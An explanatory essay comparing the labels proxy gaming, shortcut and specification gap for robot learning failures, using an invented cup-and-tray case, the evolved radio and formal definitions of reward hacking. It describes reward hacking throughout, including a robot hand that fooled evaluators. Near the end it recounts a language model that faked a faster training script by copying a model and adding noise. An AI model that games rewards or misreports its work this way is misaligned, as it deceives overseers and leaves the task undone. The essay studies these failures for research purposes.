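# Why one robot failure can be called proxy gaming, a shortcut or a specification gap

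## The robot, its reward and three standards for judging it

Many robots now learn their behaviour from data or practice, because nobody can write down the right movement for every situation in advance. A trained robot sometimes does something its makers did not want. Researchers may call this proxy gaming (also called reward hacking or specification gaming), a shortcut, or the result of a specification gap, which is a question about the task that nobody settled beforehand. These names come from different lines of research, and more than one can fit the same act. Which one a person picks depends a good deal on what they treat as correct: the reward that drove the training, the situations that the training contained, or what the designer meant.

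### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe it as learning a mapping from states to actions that maximises a cumulative numerical reward. For a robot arm that has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, the state at any moment consists of the angles of the joints, the position of the gripper and how far each drawer is open. An action is the arm's next small movement. The movement produces a new state, and the training program issues a reward, a number meant to show how well the robot is doing. The policy is the trained rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does, and π(u | x) is the probability of action u in state x. Real robots seldom have access to the full state. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes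 that they often receive only partial observations, such as what the camera can see. The same algorithms can run on those observations, though they perform somewhat worse.

The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of this sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 10 over an endless run. Santana gives a toy example in which an agent stands on either hard ground or sand and receives a reward of 1 only for staying on the sand, where there is food. The best policy is to cross to the sand and stay there. If the agent instead received the reward for staying on the hard ground, the best policy would be to stay there, because the sum includes only the discounted rewards and not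 the purpose they were meant to serve.

So where the reward comes from matters a great deal. Designers can write a formula for it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) recounts a Lego-stacking experiment in which the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.

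Designers can also use a reward model, a neural network that rates the robot's behavior from camera images. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on the drawer task with one such model, Robometer, which estimates the probability of success from eight camera frames and the instruction. Before this training, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of runs and instead pulled the upper drawer further open in 14.1%. Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When Luo and colleagues trained the same starting policy on the simulator's record of task completion, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

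Both cases used the same task, layout and learning algorithm, so the reward is the likely cause. Most failed attempts achieve little and get a low score from Robometer, but a run that opens the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores far higher. Training makes high-scoring outcomes more frequent and low-scoring ones rarer, so it replaced fumbled attempts with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. The effect also appeared on a physical arm, where the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% for the starting policy, 24.2% after training against Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion.

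Training is the period in which the algorithm adjusts the policy. Deployment is the use of the finished policy, usually without further adjustment and often without computing a reward. The training distribution is the range of situations the policy met in training and how often it met each. In reinforcement learning, the policy helps shape that distribution because each action affects which states come next. For example, an arm that never reaches the lower drawers in training collects no experience of them.

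### Learning from demonstrations

A robot can also learn without any reward. In imitation learning, an expert, usually a human operator, performs the task and the robot learns to copy it. The simplest version is behaviour cloning, which Gammelli and colleagues describe in steps. Engineers collect a dataset of states paired with the expert's actions. They choose a model with adjustable parameters, typically a neural network, and a loss that measures how far the model's actions differ from the expert's, often the mean squared difference. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to minimise the loss. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, recommends the method partly because it removes the need to design a reward.

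In behaviour cloning, small errors can take the robot into states that the expert never visited, where it has no data to guide it and makes further errors. Gammelli and colleagues call the mismatch between training data and deployment data covariate shift. They also observe that demonstrations contain much that is irrelevant to the task, and that identifying what the robot should copy is a central difficulty. If the operator always opened the middle drawer while a lamp was on, the recordings do not show whether the lamp matters.

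The absence of a reward affects the labels too. When a cloned policy opens the wrong drawer, there is no training reward for it to have exploited. One could put the loss in its place, and Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, do treat loss functions and reward functions as roughly equivalent. For the purpose of describing optimisation that is fair enough. For judging what a robot did it works less well, because a cloning loss compares an action with a recorded action and assigns no score to the result in the world. In a situation that no expert demonstrated, there is nothing to compare with. (Inverse reinforcement learning, another form of imitation, infers a reward from the demonstrations and then maximises it, which brings the possibility of gaming back.)

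### Three labels and their standards

Here, a standard is whatever a person treats as correct when judging a behaviour. Proxy gaming is behaviour that scores well on the training reward but badly on the intended objective, which is what the designer wanted the robot to achieve, whether or not they stated it. A shortcut is reliance on a feature that was correlated with success in training but is irrelevant to the task, so the behaviour fails when conditions change. A specification gap is a question about the wanted behaviour that the reward, the data and the instructions all left open. Despite the similar name, "specification gaming" is a synonym for proxy gaming and does not mean using a specification gap.

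The three terms describe different kinds of things, so it is less surprising that they can apply to the same failure. Proxy gaming is something a robot does, a shortcut is something its behaviour depends on, and a specification gap is something missing from what the designers supplied.

### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

A widely used scheme that separates three objectives can help place the labels. Ortega and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed it in 2018, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adopted it. The ideal objective, or "wishes", is the hypothetical description of good behaviour that the designers have in mind. The design objective, or "blueprint", is what they use to build the system, such as a reward function. The revealed objective, or "behaviour", is the one that best describes what actually happens.

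Rudner and Toner illustrate the scheme with a robot that has to move a mug. The designer's wish is for the mug to reach its new place within a certain time without anything being broken. The blueprint might be a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The third item is the robot's actual behaviour, which may match neither the wish nor the blueprint.

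In this scheme, proxy gaming is a gap between the designers' wishes and their blueprint, the reward function. The Lego arm did what earned it reward, but the reward function poorly captured the goal "stack the red block on the blue one". Shah and colleagues call this kind of mismatch outer misalignment.

The gap between blueprint and behaviour is called inner misalignment. Shah and colleagues include goal misgeneralisation in this category. It occurs when a policy keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for an unintended goal, even though its training feedback was correct. Their main example is a simulated agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the experimenters substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that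 one too, still navigating skilfully but incurring repeated penalties. Its reward was therefore negative, unlike that of the Lego arm, which received a high reward while failing to do what its designers wanted.

A shortcut also falls between blueprint and behaviour, at least if the blueprint is the reward function alone. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that succeed on test data resembling the training data and fail on data that differ systematically from them. Applying that definition requires knowing the training distribution, which the scheme leaves out, because wishes, blueprint and behaviour are all objectives and none describes a range of situations. *DeepMind Research Shows How To Build Safe AI Systems*, Analytics India Magazine's account of the original proposal, lists shifts in distribution under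 robustness, separately from the three specifications.

Shah and colleagues allow a policy to have one set of goals in training and another in testing, and they note that their definition does not yield a unique revealed objective. The agent among the spheres has to be described this way, because "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in the right order" both fit what it did in training, and only the change of partner distinguishes them.

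Another way to deal with the omission is to widen the blueprint. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward. Under that usage, an unvaried set of training partners is a defect in the blueprint, and the failure among the spheres belongs to the same gap as proxy gaming. The agent's conduct and training are the same on either reading, and only the scope of the word "specification" differs.

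Specification gaps are hard to fit into the scheme for a different reason. They lie between wishes and blueprint, but the blueprint leaves something out, whereas the Lego reward was wrong. Sometimes the wishes leave it out too. Krakovna and colleagues describe false assumptions that nobody made explicitly, "details that simply never occurred to the designer". For a system that manages traffic, such an assumption might be that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs. If the designer never thought about a case, they probably had no objective "in mind" for it, and the analyst has to reconstruct the ideal objective.

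### How researchers use the words

Published work does not always keep these labels separate. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome, and a few lines later they describe an agent that finds a "shortcut" to a large reward. Geirhos and colleagues, discussing reinforcement learning, write that reward functions contain shortcuts that permit reward hacking. Their example is a program that paused a game of Tetris to avoid losing.

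Recent papers still describe reward hacking as taking shortcuts. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that generate video of robots at work and reports that they exploit "visual shortcuts" to raise their scores. They hide physical defects with blur or shadow, or generate scenes in which hardly anything moves. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that answer questions about images and reports that imperfect rewards "induce shortcut learning". When the reward scored only the form of an answer, a stronger model acting as judge classed up to 48.1% of outputs as reward hacking. Yao and colleagues sort these failures into kinds of shortcut.

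In most of these passages, a shortcut is an easy route to reward. It need not involve a misleading feature, and the failure can appear without any change between training and deployment. Flipping the Lego block, for example, was a failure from the first time it happened. A shortcut in the sense used by Geirhos and colleagues, by contrast, can pass every test that resembles the training data.

Different authors sometimes classify much the same failure differently. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that favoured men when it judged job applicants by their résumés, and they attribute this failure to shortcuts. Rudner and Toner describe a résumé-screening tool at Amazon that gave lower ratings to applications containing the word "women's". They class it as misspecification because its builders wanted strong candidates but set it to find people similar to past recruits.

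Stricter vocabulary would remove some of this confusion, but probably not all of it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the flipped block is a good sign for someone testing a learning algorithm, since the algorithm found a new way to reach its objective, but a problem for someone who wants the blocks stacked. Geirhos and colleagues say of their own definition that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". If everyone gave each label a single meaning, why would the labels still diverge over one act by one robot? Does the difference lie in the agent, where an experiment on the policy might detect it, or in the standard the analyst applied?

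## One behaviour given three labels

The robot with the cup and the tray and its numbers are invented. Inventing them keeps the counting exact and makes it possible to change only the standard while the robot stays the same.

### The cup and the tray

A robot arm must put a cup in a tray. During training, bolts hold the tray at one spot on a table, place A, where it exactly fills a painted rectangle. At the end of each attempt, the training program checks where the cup is and gives a reward of 1 if it rests inside the rectangle and 0 otherwise. The program does not check the tray, which seems harmless while the tray cannot move. After training, the policy puts the cup at A every time.

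The robot then operates in a room where people sometimes move the tray. Over 1,000 runs, the tray is at A 900 times and at another spot, B, 100 times. The painted rectangle stays where it was. The robot puts the cup at A every time, so in 100 runs the cup ends up on the bare table.

A policy that used a camera to find the tray and put the cup in it, wherever the tray was, would also have earned 1 on every training run. In deployment, the two policies do the same thing on 900 runs, so any difference in their results must come from the other 100.

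How well each one did depends on what counts as a success. We could apply the coded reward (the program's rule about the rectangle) to recordings of the deployment runs, count the runs that end with the cup in the tray, or show the designer the 100 recordings with a moved tray and ask where the cup should have gone. Suppose the designer, who had never thought about it, answers "at A" for 60 and "in the tray" for 40. Perhaps in the 60 a cleaner had pushed the tray aside for a minute while somebody waited to collect the cup at A, and in the 40 the whole work area had moved to B.

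| What counts as success | Robot that always uses A | Robot that follows the tray |
|---|---|---|
| Cup in the rectangle (coded reward) | 1,000 | 900 |
| Cup in the tray | 900 | 1,000 |
| Designer's answer, asked afterwards | 900 + 60 = 960 | 900 + 40 = 940 |

The robot that always uses A does better than the tray-follower by the coded reward, worse by "cup in tray", and slightly better by the designer's answers. That last result could easily reverse. If p is the share of moved-tray runs in which the designer prefers A, the robot that always uses A succeeds in 900 + 100p runs and the tray-follower in 900 + 100(1 − p), so the tray-follower leads when p is below ½. Neither gets all 1,000 right, which would require telling the cleaner's visit from a real move. If nothing in the camera image separates the two, no policy can expect to do better than 960.

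### Reading off the labels

By the coded reward, the robot has no failures at all. Someone who starts from that score and then sees 100 cups on the bare table will probably conclude that the rectangle was a bad stand-in for the goal. The robot got full marks on the training reward and missed the intended objective, which is proxy gaming. (There is a formal test for whether a reward and an objective can come apart like this.)

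The failure looks like a shortcut if we judge the robot by "cup in tray" and compare deployment with training. The robot succeeded in every training run but fails whenever the tray is at B. On this account, the tray's position is the task-relevant factor, the feature of the scene that should determine where the arm goes. Place A merely coincided with that position throughout training.

Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example with the same structure. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, and when position no longer predicted shape, its performance fell to random guessing. They point out that the network could not have inferred from those training pictures that shape was the intended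 cue. Similarly, runs with a bolted tray contain no evidence that the tray matters rather than its location.

The designer's later answers suggest a specification gap, because nobody had settled what should happen to the cup when the tray moves. When the same recordings are rescored using those answers, 60 of the 100 runs that failed by "cup in tray" become successes and 40 remain failures, while 60 of the tray-follower's successes become failures. The designer may have been reporting a wish they already held or making a new decision, but either way the reward, the training runs and the instructions contained no answer.

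Whether the failure is called proxy gaming or a shortcut, the goal here is "cup in tray" and the 100 runs are the same. The analyst compares those runs with the reward rule to identify proxy gaming, and with the training conditions to identify a shortcut. Counting failures more carefully will therefore not help anyone choose between the two labels.

### Two rewards, one set of weights

Suppose another team trains the same arm with a better rule, one that pays 1 when the cup rests in the tray, wherever the tray is. Everything else stays the same. Call the original rule R_rect and the better one R_tray. While the bolts hold, the tray fills the rectangle, so a cup is inside one exactly when it is inside the other. For every state x that can occur in training,

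R_rect(x) = R_tray(x)

A policy's weights are the numbers that the learning algorithm adjusts. Write θₖ for the weights after k updates. Both teams start their random number generators from the same value, the seed, so they begin with the same weights θ₀. Now suppose that after k updates they still have the same weights. Their arms then choose the same actions, because any random exploration comes from the same seed. The simulator produces the same states. The two rules pay the same rewards, because they agree on all of those states. The algorithm computes the next weights from exactly these ingredients:

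θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, states, actions, rewards, random numbers)

Here U is the update procedure. Given the same inputs, it returns the same θₖ₊₁, and the same holds for every later update. Both teams therefore finish with identical weights, and their robots behave identically in all 1,000 deployment runs.

The labels are different, though. The original team's reward would give points for a cup at A when the tray is at B, so its robot looks like a case of proxy gaming. The other team's robot leaves the cup on the same patch of bare table, but its reward correctly accounts for the tray's position. That robot misses out on reward, scoring only 900, so it makes little sense to say it is gaming the reward. Its failure looks like a shortcut, or like goal misgeneralisation. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, separate specification gaming from goal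 misgeneralisation by whether the reward was poorly chosen or correct. That distinction puts the first robot under specification gaming and the second under goal misgeneralisation. Nobody could tell which robot is which by examining the weights, because the only difference is how the reward code handles a moved tray, and no training run tested that.

Even if someone had written all of the designer's later answers into the reward in advance, training would have produced the same weights. That reward would have differed from R_rect and R_tray only when the tray was away from A, which never happened in training because the tray was bolted there.

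The derivation assumes that the algorithm uses only the numerical values of the reward. An algorithm that could also read the reward program's text might produce a different result. The rules must also agree on every state the arm reaches, including by accident. If an exploring arm tore the tray loose, it would create a state on which they disagree. Exact repetition is realistic only in simulation, and even there parallel processors can introduce tiny differences by adding numbers in a different order. For a physical arm, the derivation shows only that any given outcome of training is equally probable under either rule, which is still enough for the argument.

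Despite the derivation, the policy that always uses A and the policy that follows the tray are different, and moving the tray reveals the difference immediately. The derivation also doesn't predict which one training will produce, since both earn full marks. That depends on factors such as the network's structure. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have taken the positional shortcut with the stars and moons. Similarly, an arm whose sensors reported only the gripper's position relative to the tray could hardly have learned anything except to follow the tray, under either reward. Always using A is a property of the agent, but in this example the agent's properties don't determine whether to call the resulting failure proxy gaming or a shortcut.

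The reward code is also a fact, and the two teams' code differs. With the cup, anyone can read the program and see what reward it would have given. But when people supply the reward, there may be no program to read. The post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, for example, discusses a language model whose label depended on how human raters would have reacted to an answer the model never gave.

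### The evolved radio

Real cases are less tidy. A well-known one involves an electronic circuit instead of a robot, and artificial evolution instead of reinforcement learning. The engineer Paul Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal repeating 25,000 times per second. A capacitor discharging through a resistor usually sets the timing. Large capacitors are difficult to put on a chip, so Layzell wanted an oscillator without any.

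*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment with Layzell's "evolvable motherboard", a grid of electronic switches with ten transistors plugged into it. A computer set the switches to form a physical circuit, measured its output and gave the circuit a score, called its fitness. A genetic algorithm favoured the settings with higher scores and recombined them to make the next generation of circuits. Fitness plays the same role here as the training reward does for a robot.

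Layzell's preliminary experiments rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of an oscillation. That gave evolution almost nothing to work with, because a chance arrangement of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate. So Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output, even if the output was just noise. For signals above 60 Hz the fitness was

a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

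Here a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, f_target is 25 kHz, and k is a constant. The ratio f_min / f_max is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and shrinks as the frequency varies more. The last bracket is largest when f equals f_target. For a circuit at or below 60 Hz, the score was just a. The readings were 100 microseconds apart, so the measurement covered 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency.

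Half of the 20 runs produced genuine oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. But on an oscilloscope, some circuits with high fitness showed signals of only 10 to 50 millivolts, with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. These circuits were radio receivers. The metal tracks of the circuit board served as an aerial, and the transistors amplified radio waves from nearby PCs in the laboratory. Over 2 milliseconds, those waves were steady enough to earn a good score.

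Proxy gaming fits most directly, since these circuits had high fitness but did not oscillate stably. The list *Specification gaming examples in AI* explicitly includes evolutionary algorithms that game a fitness function. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine learning results, also classify the radio as reward hacking. They separate reward hacking caused by flawed rewards from reward hacking caused by insufficiently constrained environments, and they put the radio in the second group. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment specify the task together, and the radio could have gone in either group. Bird and Layzell point out that evolution took advantage of a formula that rewarded amplifiers even for noise, but the formula would have done less harm if there had been no computers in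 the room.

Unlike the rectangle and the tray in the cup case, which always coincided during training, fitness and oscillation diverged in the radio case while evolution was still running. A test inside a shielded box, for instance, would have given the receivers a low score and sent evolution in another direction. The argument about identical weights therefore does not apply to the radio. The charge of proxy gaming is stronger here than against the cup robot because it rests on scores that the circuits actually received.

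The radio also relied on a shortcut. The circuits earned their scores in the presence of the computers' emissions, which have nothing to do with whether a circuit can generate its own signal. The signal would presumably disappear in a room without computers. Bird and Layzell report similar dependence in related circuits. Some circuits in earlier experiments stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, and some of the evolved oscillators ran only until someone disconnected a nearby soldering iron from the mains. Bird and Layzell say that such circuits "do not always generalise well", and compare them to organisms that live in unvarying habitats. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case, in which rats seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint.

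The radio is a slightly awkward example of a shortcut. A shortcut is supposed to work as long as conditions resemble training, but the radio's output looked bad on an oscilloscope in the same laboratory where it had evolved. The label fits only if the 2-millisecond measurement is part of the training conditions, so that measuring for longer counts as a change.

There was also a specification gap, because nothing in the fitness formula required the signal to originate inside the circuit. The experimenters had included the 60 Hz limit to exclude one outside source, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, but they had no corresponding rule to exclude signals from computers.

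The makers later described the result favourably. The 2002 paper presents the radio as a novel sensor, and as only the second device to have acquired its sensors in a way that resembles natural evolution. (The other was an electrochemical "ear" that the cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958.) A year later, in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, Bird, Layzell and colleagues recommended such systems to artists as a source of behaviour that no designer had specified. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), the journalist Sam Williams wrote that the circuit had cheated. Layzell told Williams that his own reaction was "a mixture of respect and humor", and compared it to seeing a child solve a common problem in an original way.

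This partly resembles the case of the 60 cups that turned out to be in the right place. The cup designer decided that A was where those cups belonged in the original task. Bird and Layzell found the receiver valuable for a different purpose, the study of how new senses arise. They did not decide that it would do as an oscillator, and it still did not work as one.

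## Proxy gaming, judged by the reward

The radio is a clear case of proxy gaming because its circuits had high fitness but were poor oscillators. Less clear cases depend on what counts as doing badly on the intended objective, and on whether the behaviour must actually have received high reward in training or only would have received it. Researchers have answered these questions differently, so the same robot can meet one definition of proxy gaming but not another.

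### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed the first formal definition. It applies to a pair of reward functions, R₁ and R₂, and not to a robot. J₁(π) stands for the discounted total that a policy π can expect to earn under R₁, and J₂(π) for its total under R₂. The pair is hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

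J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

π′ is then better than π under R₁ but worse under R₂. If the set contains no two such policies, R₁ and R₂ are an unhackable pair.

For the cup robot, the two rewards are R_rect (cup in the rectangle) and R_tray (cup in the tray). In the deployment room, the average rewards per run were

J_rect(follow the tray) = 0.9 < J_rect(always A) = 1

J_tray(follow the tray) = 1 > J_tray(always A) = 0.9

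so the pair is hackable in deployment. In training it is unhackable, because the two rules always agree there and no two policies can satisfy the inequalities. The set of policies matters as well. If the only options were the tray-follower and an arm that never picks up the cup, the tray-follower would win under both rules, and the pair would be unhackable even in the room with the moving tray.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a household robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, for an owner who cares about all three equally. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, with nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable because no choice of rooms earns more reward than another while cleaning fewer rooms. A reward of 1 for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen, though the owner would prefer the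 two clean rooms.

That first verdict assumes that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can also decide by coin toss, the two-room reward becomes hackable, even though neither the reward nor the owner's wishes have changed. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic only on heads, has an expected score of 0.5 under the two-room reward and 1.5 by the owner's count. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both, which is better under the reward but worse by the owner's count.

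Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes all stochastic policies (those that may act at random), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Their second theorem is that, for finite sets of policies, any reward has a less trivial unhackable partner. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected form of this theorem, which requires that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line.

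Learning algorithms commonly search among stochastic policies, so almost any imperfect reward forms a hackable pair with the objective it stands in for. Hackability is therefore a useful warning to someone designing a reward but a poor way to classify a failure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we cannot tell from hackability whether the trained policy performs well or badly. The definition of hackability is also symmetric, so it does not depend on which reward was used in training. R_rect and R_tray are a hackable pair in the deployment room whichever one a team used, so the definition cannot distinguish the two teams whose arms ended up with identical weights.

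### Worse than what?

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argued that requiring a reward to be unhackable is too strict. They also objected to calling every harmful reward a hacked proxy. A robot trained on the exact negative of the true reward would perform terribly, but that negative was never a plausible proxy for the objective.

Their own definition relies on a base policy, some reference behaviour that exists before the training. A reward R̃ counts as a proxy for the true reward R if the two have a positive correlation over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does:

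J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human ones. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The base policy imitates human driving, and when cars drive that way, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes. After training on average speed, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps to the highway. Traffic already on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward was about −2,300 for the base policy and −57,400 for the trained one.

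The choice of base policy hardly matters with a fall that large, but it does matter for the cup robot. The robot that always uses A cannot be the base policy, because it earns 1 from the rectangle rule on every run and a correlation with a constant is undefined. Suppose instead that the base policy is an older arm that followed the tray but dropped the cup on the floor in 20% of runs, wherever the tray was. It earned the rectangle reward in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of runs and got the cup into the tray in 80%. The correlation between the two rewards is then about 0.80, so the rectangle rule qualifies as a proxy. The robot that always uses A gets the cup into the tray in 90% of runs, more often than the older arm, so it is not reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

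If the older arm drops the cup in only 5% of runs, the correlation is about 0.56, which is still positive, but the older arm now succeeds 95% of the time. The new robot succeeds only 90% of the time, so it now counts as reward hacking, even though its weights, the room and both rewards haven't changed. The verdict changes when the older arm's drop rate passes 10%.

Laidlaw and colleagues have a reasonable defence of the reference policy. Designers choose a proxy with some ordinary range of behaviour in mind, and if the trained policy does worse than that behaviour, they might as well have kept the reference policy. This is a good test of whether the training was worth doing, but it also means that the same robot behaviour can count as reward hacking when compared with a good reference policy and not when compared with a worse one.

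Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, define a misspecified reward without using a reference policy. They call a reward misspecified if the policy that is optimal for it does worse on the true objective than the best possible policy. On this test, the rectangle rule is misspecified in the deployment room, by 0.9 to 1, regardless of any older arm. A drawback of the test is that even the slightest shortfall counts as misspecification.

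### Scoring and reinforcement

People often merge two criteria for proxy gaming. Under what can be called the scoring criterion, a failure is proxy gaming if the training reward function scores it highly. The reinforcement criterion also requires that the failure happened during training and earned reward there, so that the algorithm made it more frequent. The best-known cases meet both criteria, so nobody needs to say which one they mean.

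The flipped Lego block is a case of proxy gaming. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated arm 7.5 seconds to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. They therefore added smaller rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, with 1 for the completed stack. A grasp counted if the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which the designers said was possible only if the arm was holding it.

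While they were still designing these payments, one version of the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. The arm flipped the brick over and collected the reward. Krakovna and colleagues' later retelling mentions only the height of the block's bottom face, but in Popov and colleagues' account the fault lay in the payment for grasping. They also report an arm that would not stack, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Both failures earned reward in training, and the reward explains why training preserved them. (With the finished design, the policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.)

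The cup robot meets only the scoring criterion. The rectangle rule gives 1 for a recording of a cup on the bare table at A, but no such recording exists from training because the tray was always there.

Training did reinforce the movement, since it rewarded the arm thousands of times for putting a cup at A. But the movement was a failure because the tray was absent, and training never rewarded it in that condition. Every learned failure contains some movement that earned reward earlier, so if the movement alone were enough to meet the reinforcement criterion, the criterion would exclude hardly anything.

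The difference matters in practice because changing the reward can remove a failure that the reward reinforced. Luo and colleagues tried this with the arm that opened the wrong drawer. After each run, they copied the simulator's state, moved every object that the instruction had not named back to its starting position, rendered the camera frames again and had Robometer score those instead. The wrong drawer now appeared closed, so opening it no longer looked like progress. Training on the new scores led to a wrong-drawer failure rate 8.3 percentage points lower than training on the old ones. In a related task, where the arm had learned to stack the wrong object, that failure disappeared and the success rate rose from 19% to 82%. But switching to the tray rule would not have helped the cup robot, since the two teams' weights were identical.

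### The hand in front of the camera

Both criteria assume that we know what the training reward was. In the Lego experiment it was the output of a short program. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced that program with human judgement, in three connected steps. An evaluator watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and clicks on the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns from the clicks to assign a reward to each moment of behaviour. The policy trains on the predictor's output while more clicks come in. The predictor assumes that the probability of an evaluator choosing clip 1 over clip 2 is

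P(clip 1) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The paper does not mention this example, which later became famous.

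The formula shows how hovering could be rewarded. If evaluators chose a clip of the hovering hand over a clip of an obvious miss nine times out of ten, the predictor would fit their choices best when the hovering clip's sum of predicted rewards was higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. (The frequencies here are invented, because OpenAI published none.) If evaluators could not tell hovering from a real grasp, they would choose each about half the time, and the two sums would be about equal. The policy would then gain nothing from learning the harder movement. To fix this, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. If evaluators then chose the real grasp over hovering nine times out of ten, the real grasp's sum would be higher by about 2.2.

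The number the policy received was the predictor's output. If that output is the reward, and the objective is to have the object in the grip, then hovering is proxy gaming by both criteria, because it scored well and did so during training.

One could argue, however, that the clicks are the real reward, since the predictor only summarises them. People also favoured the hovering hand in their clicks, so the scoring criterion still holds. The reinforcement criterion holds only indirectly, because in the experiments that Christiano and colleagues describe, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did and the predictor supplied the reward for the rest. Christiano and colleagues also state the agent's goal, informally, as producing behaviour that the human prefers. If that is taken literally, the clicks are the objective, and the hovering hand achieved it.

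Someone else might say that the evaluators were trying to reward grasping, so the reward is the judgement they would have given with the white lines in place. On this view, hovering scores badly and so fails the scoring criterion, and the evaluators are at fault for giving mistaken feedback. The failure can't be called goal misgeneralisation either, because that requires the training feedback to have been correct.

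Published accounts differ on what the robot hand fooled. OpenAI's post and Krakovna and colleagues' account both describe it as tricking the evaluators, while Skalse and colleagues cite the same post for a robot that tricks the reward model. The difference is probably unintentional, but the first description puts the error in the evaluators' judgments of the scene, and the second puts it in the reward model trained on those judgments.

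An experiment with the video game Pong shows that the error can occur later in that chain. Christiano and colleagues replaced the evaluators with a program whose choices always agreed with the game's own scoring. When the predictor learned only from comparisons made at the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without winning any, which led to extremely long volleys. Unlike the hovering hand, which did well on both the predictor and the comparisons, this behavior is proxy gaming only when judged by the predictor. The program making the comparisons would have chosen a clip in which the agent won a point.

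The ambiguity affects more robots now that learned reward models like Robometer are in use. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge robot behaviour, reports that language-model researchers have measured how far a policy can optimise against a reward model before performance on the true objective starts to fall. Hardly anyone in robotics has studied this, and the existing evidence on whether a reward model resists hacking comes from the people who built it.

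### Gaming a reward and gaming a task

The blog post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that the phrase covers two phenomena. One is the exploitation of a misspecified reward, in which training reinforces behaviour that the developers did not want the reward to favour. The other is task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task set in words. In an example from the evaluation organisation METR, researchers asked OpenAI's language model o1-preview to make a training script run faster without changing what it did. o1-preview rewrote the script to copy an existing model and add random noise to its weights, so that it looked as if training had taken place.

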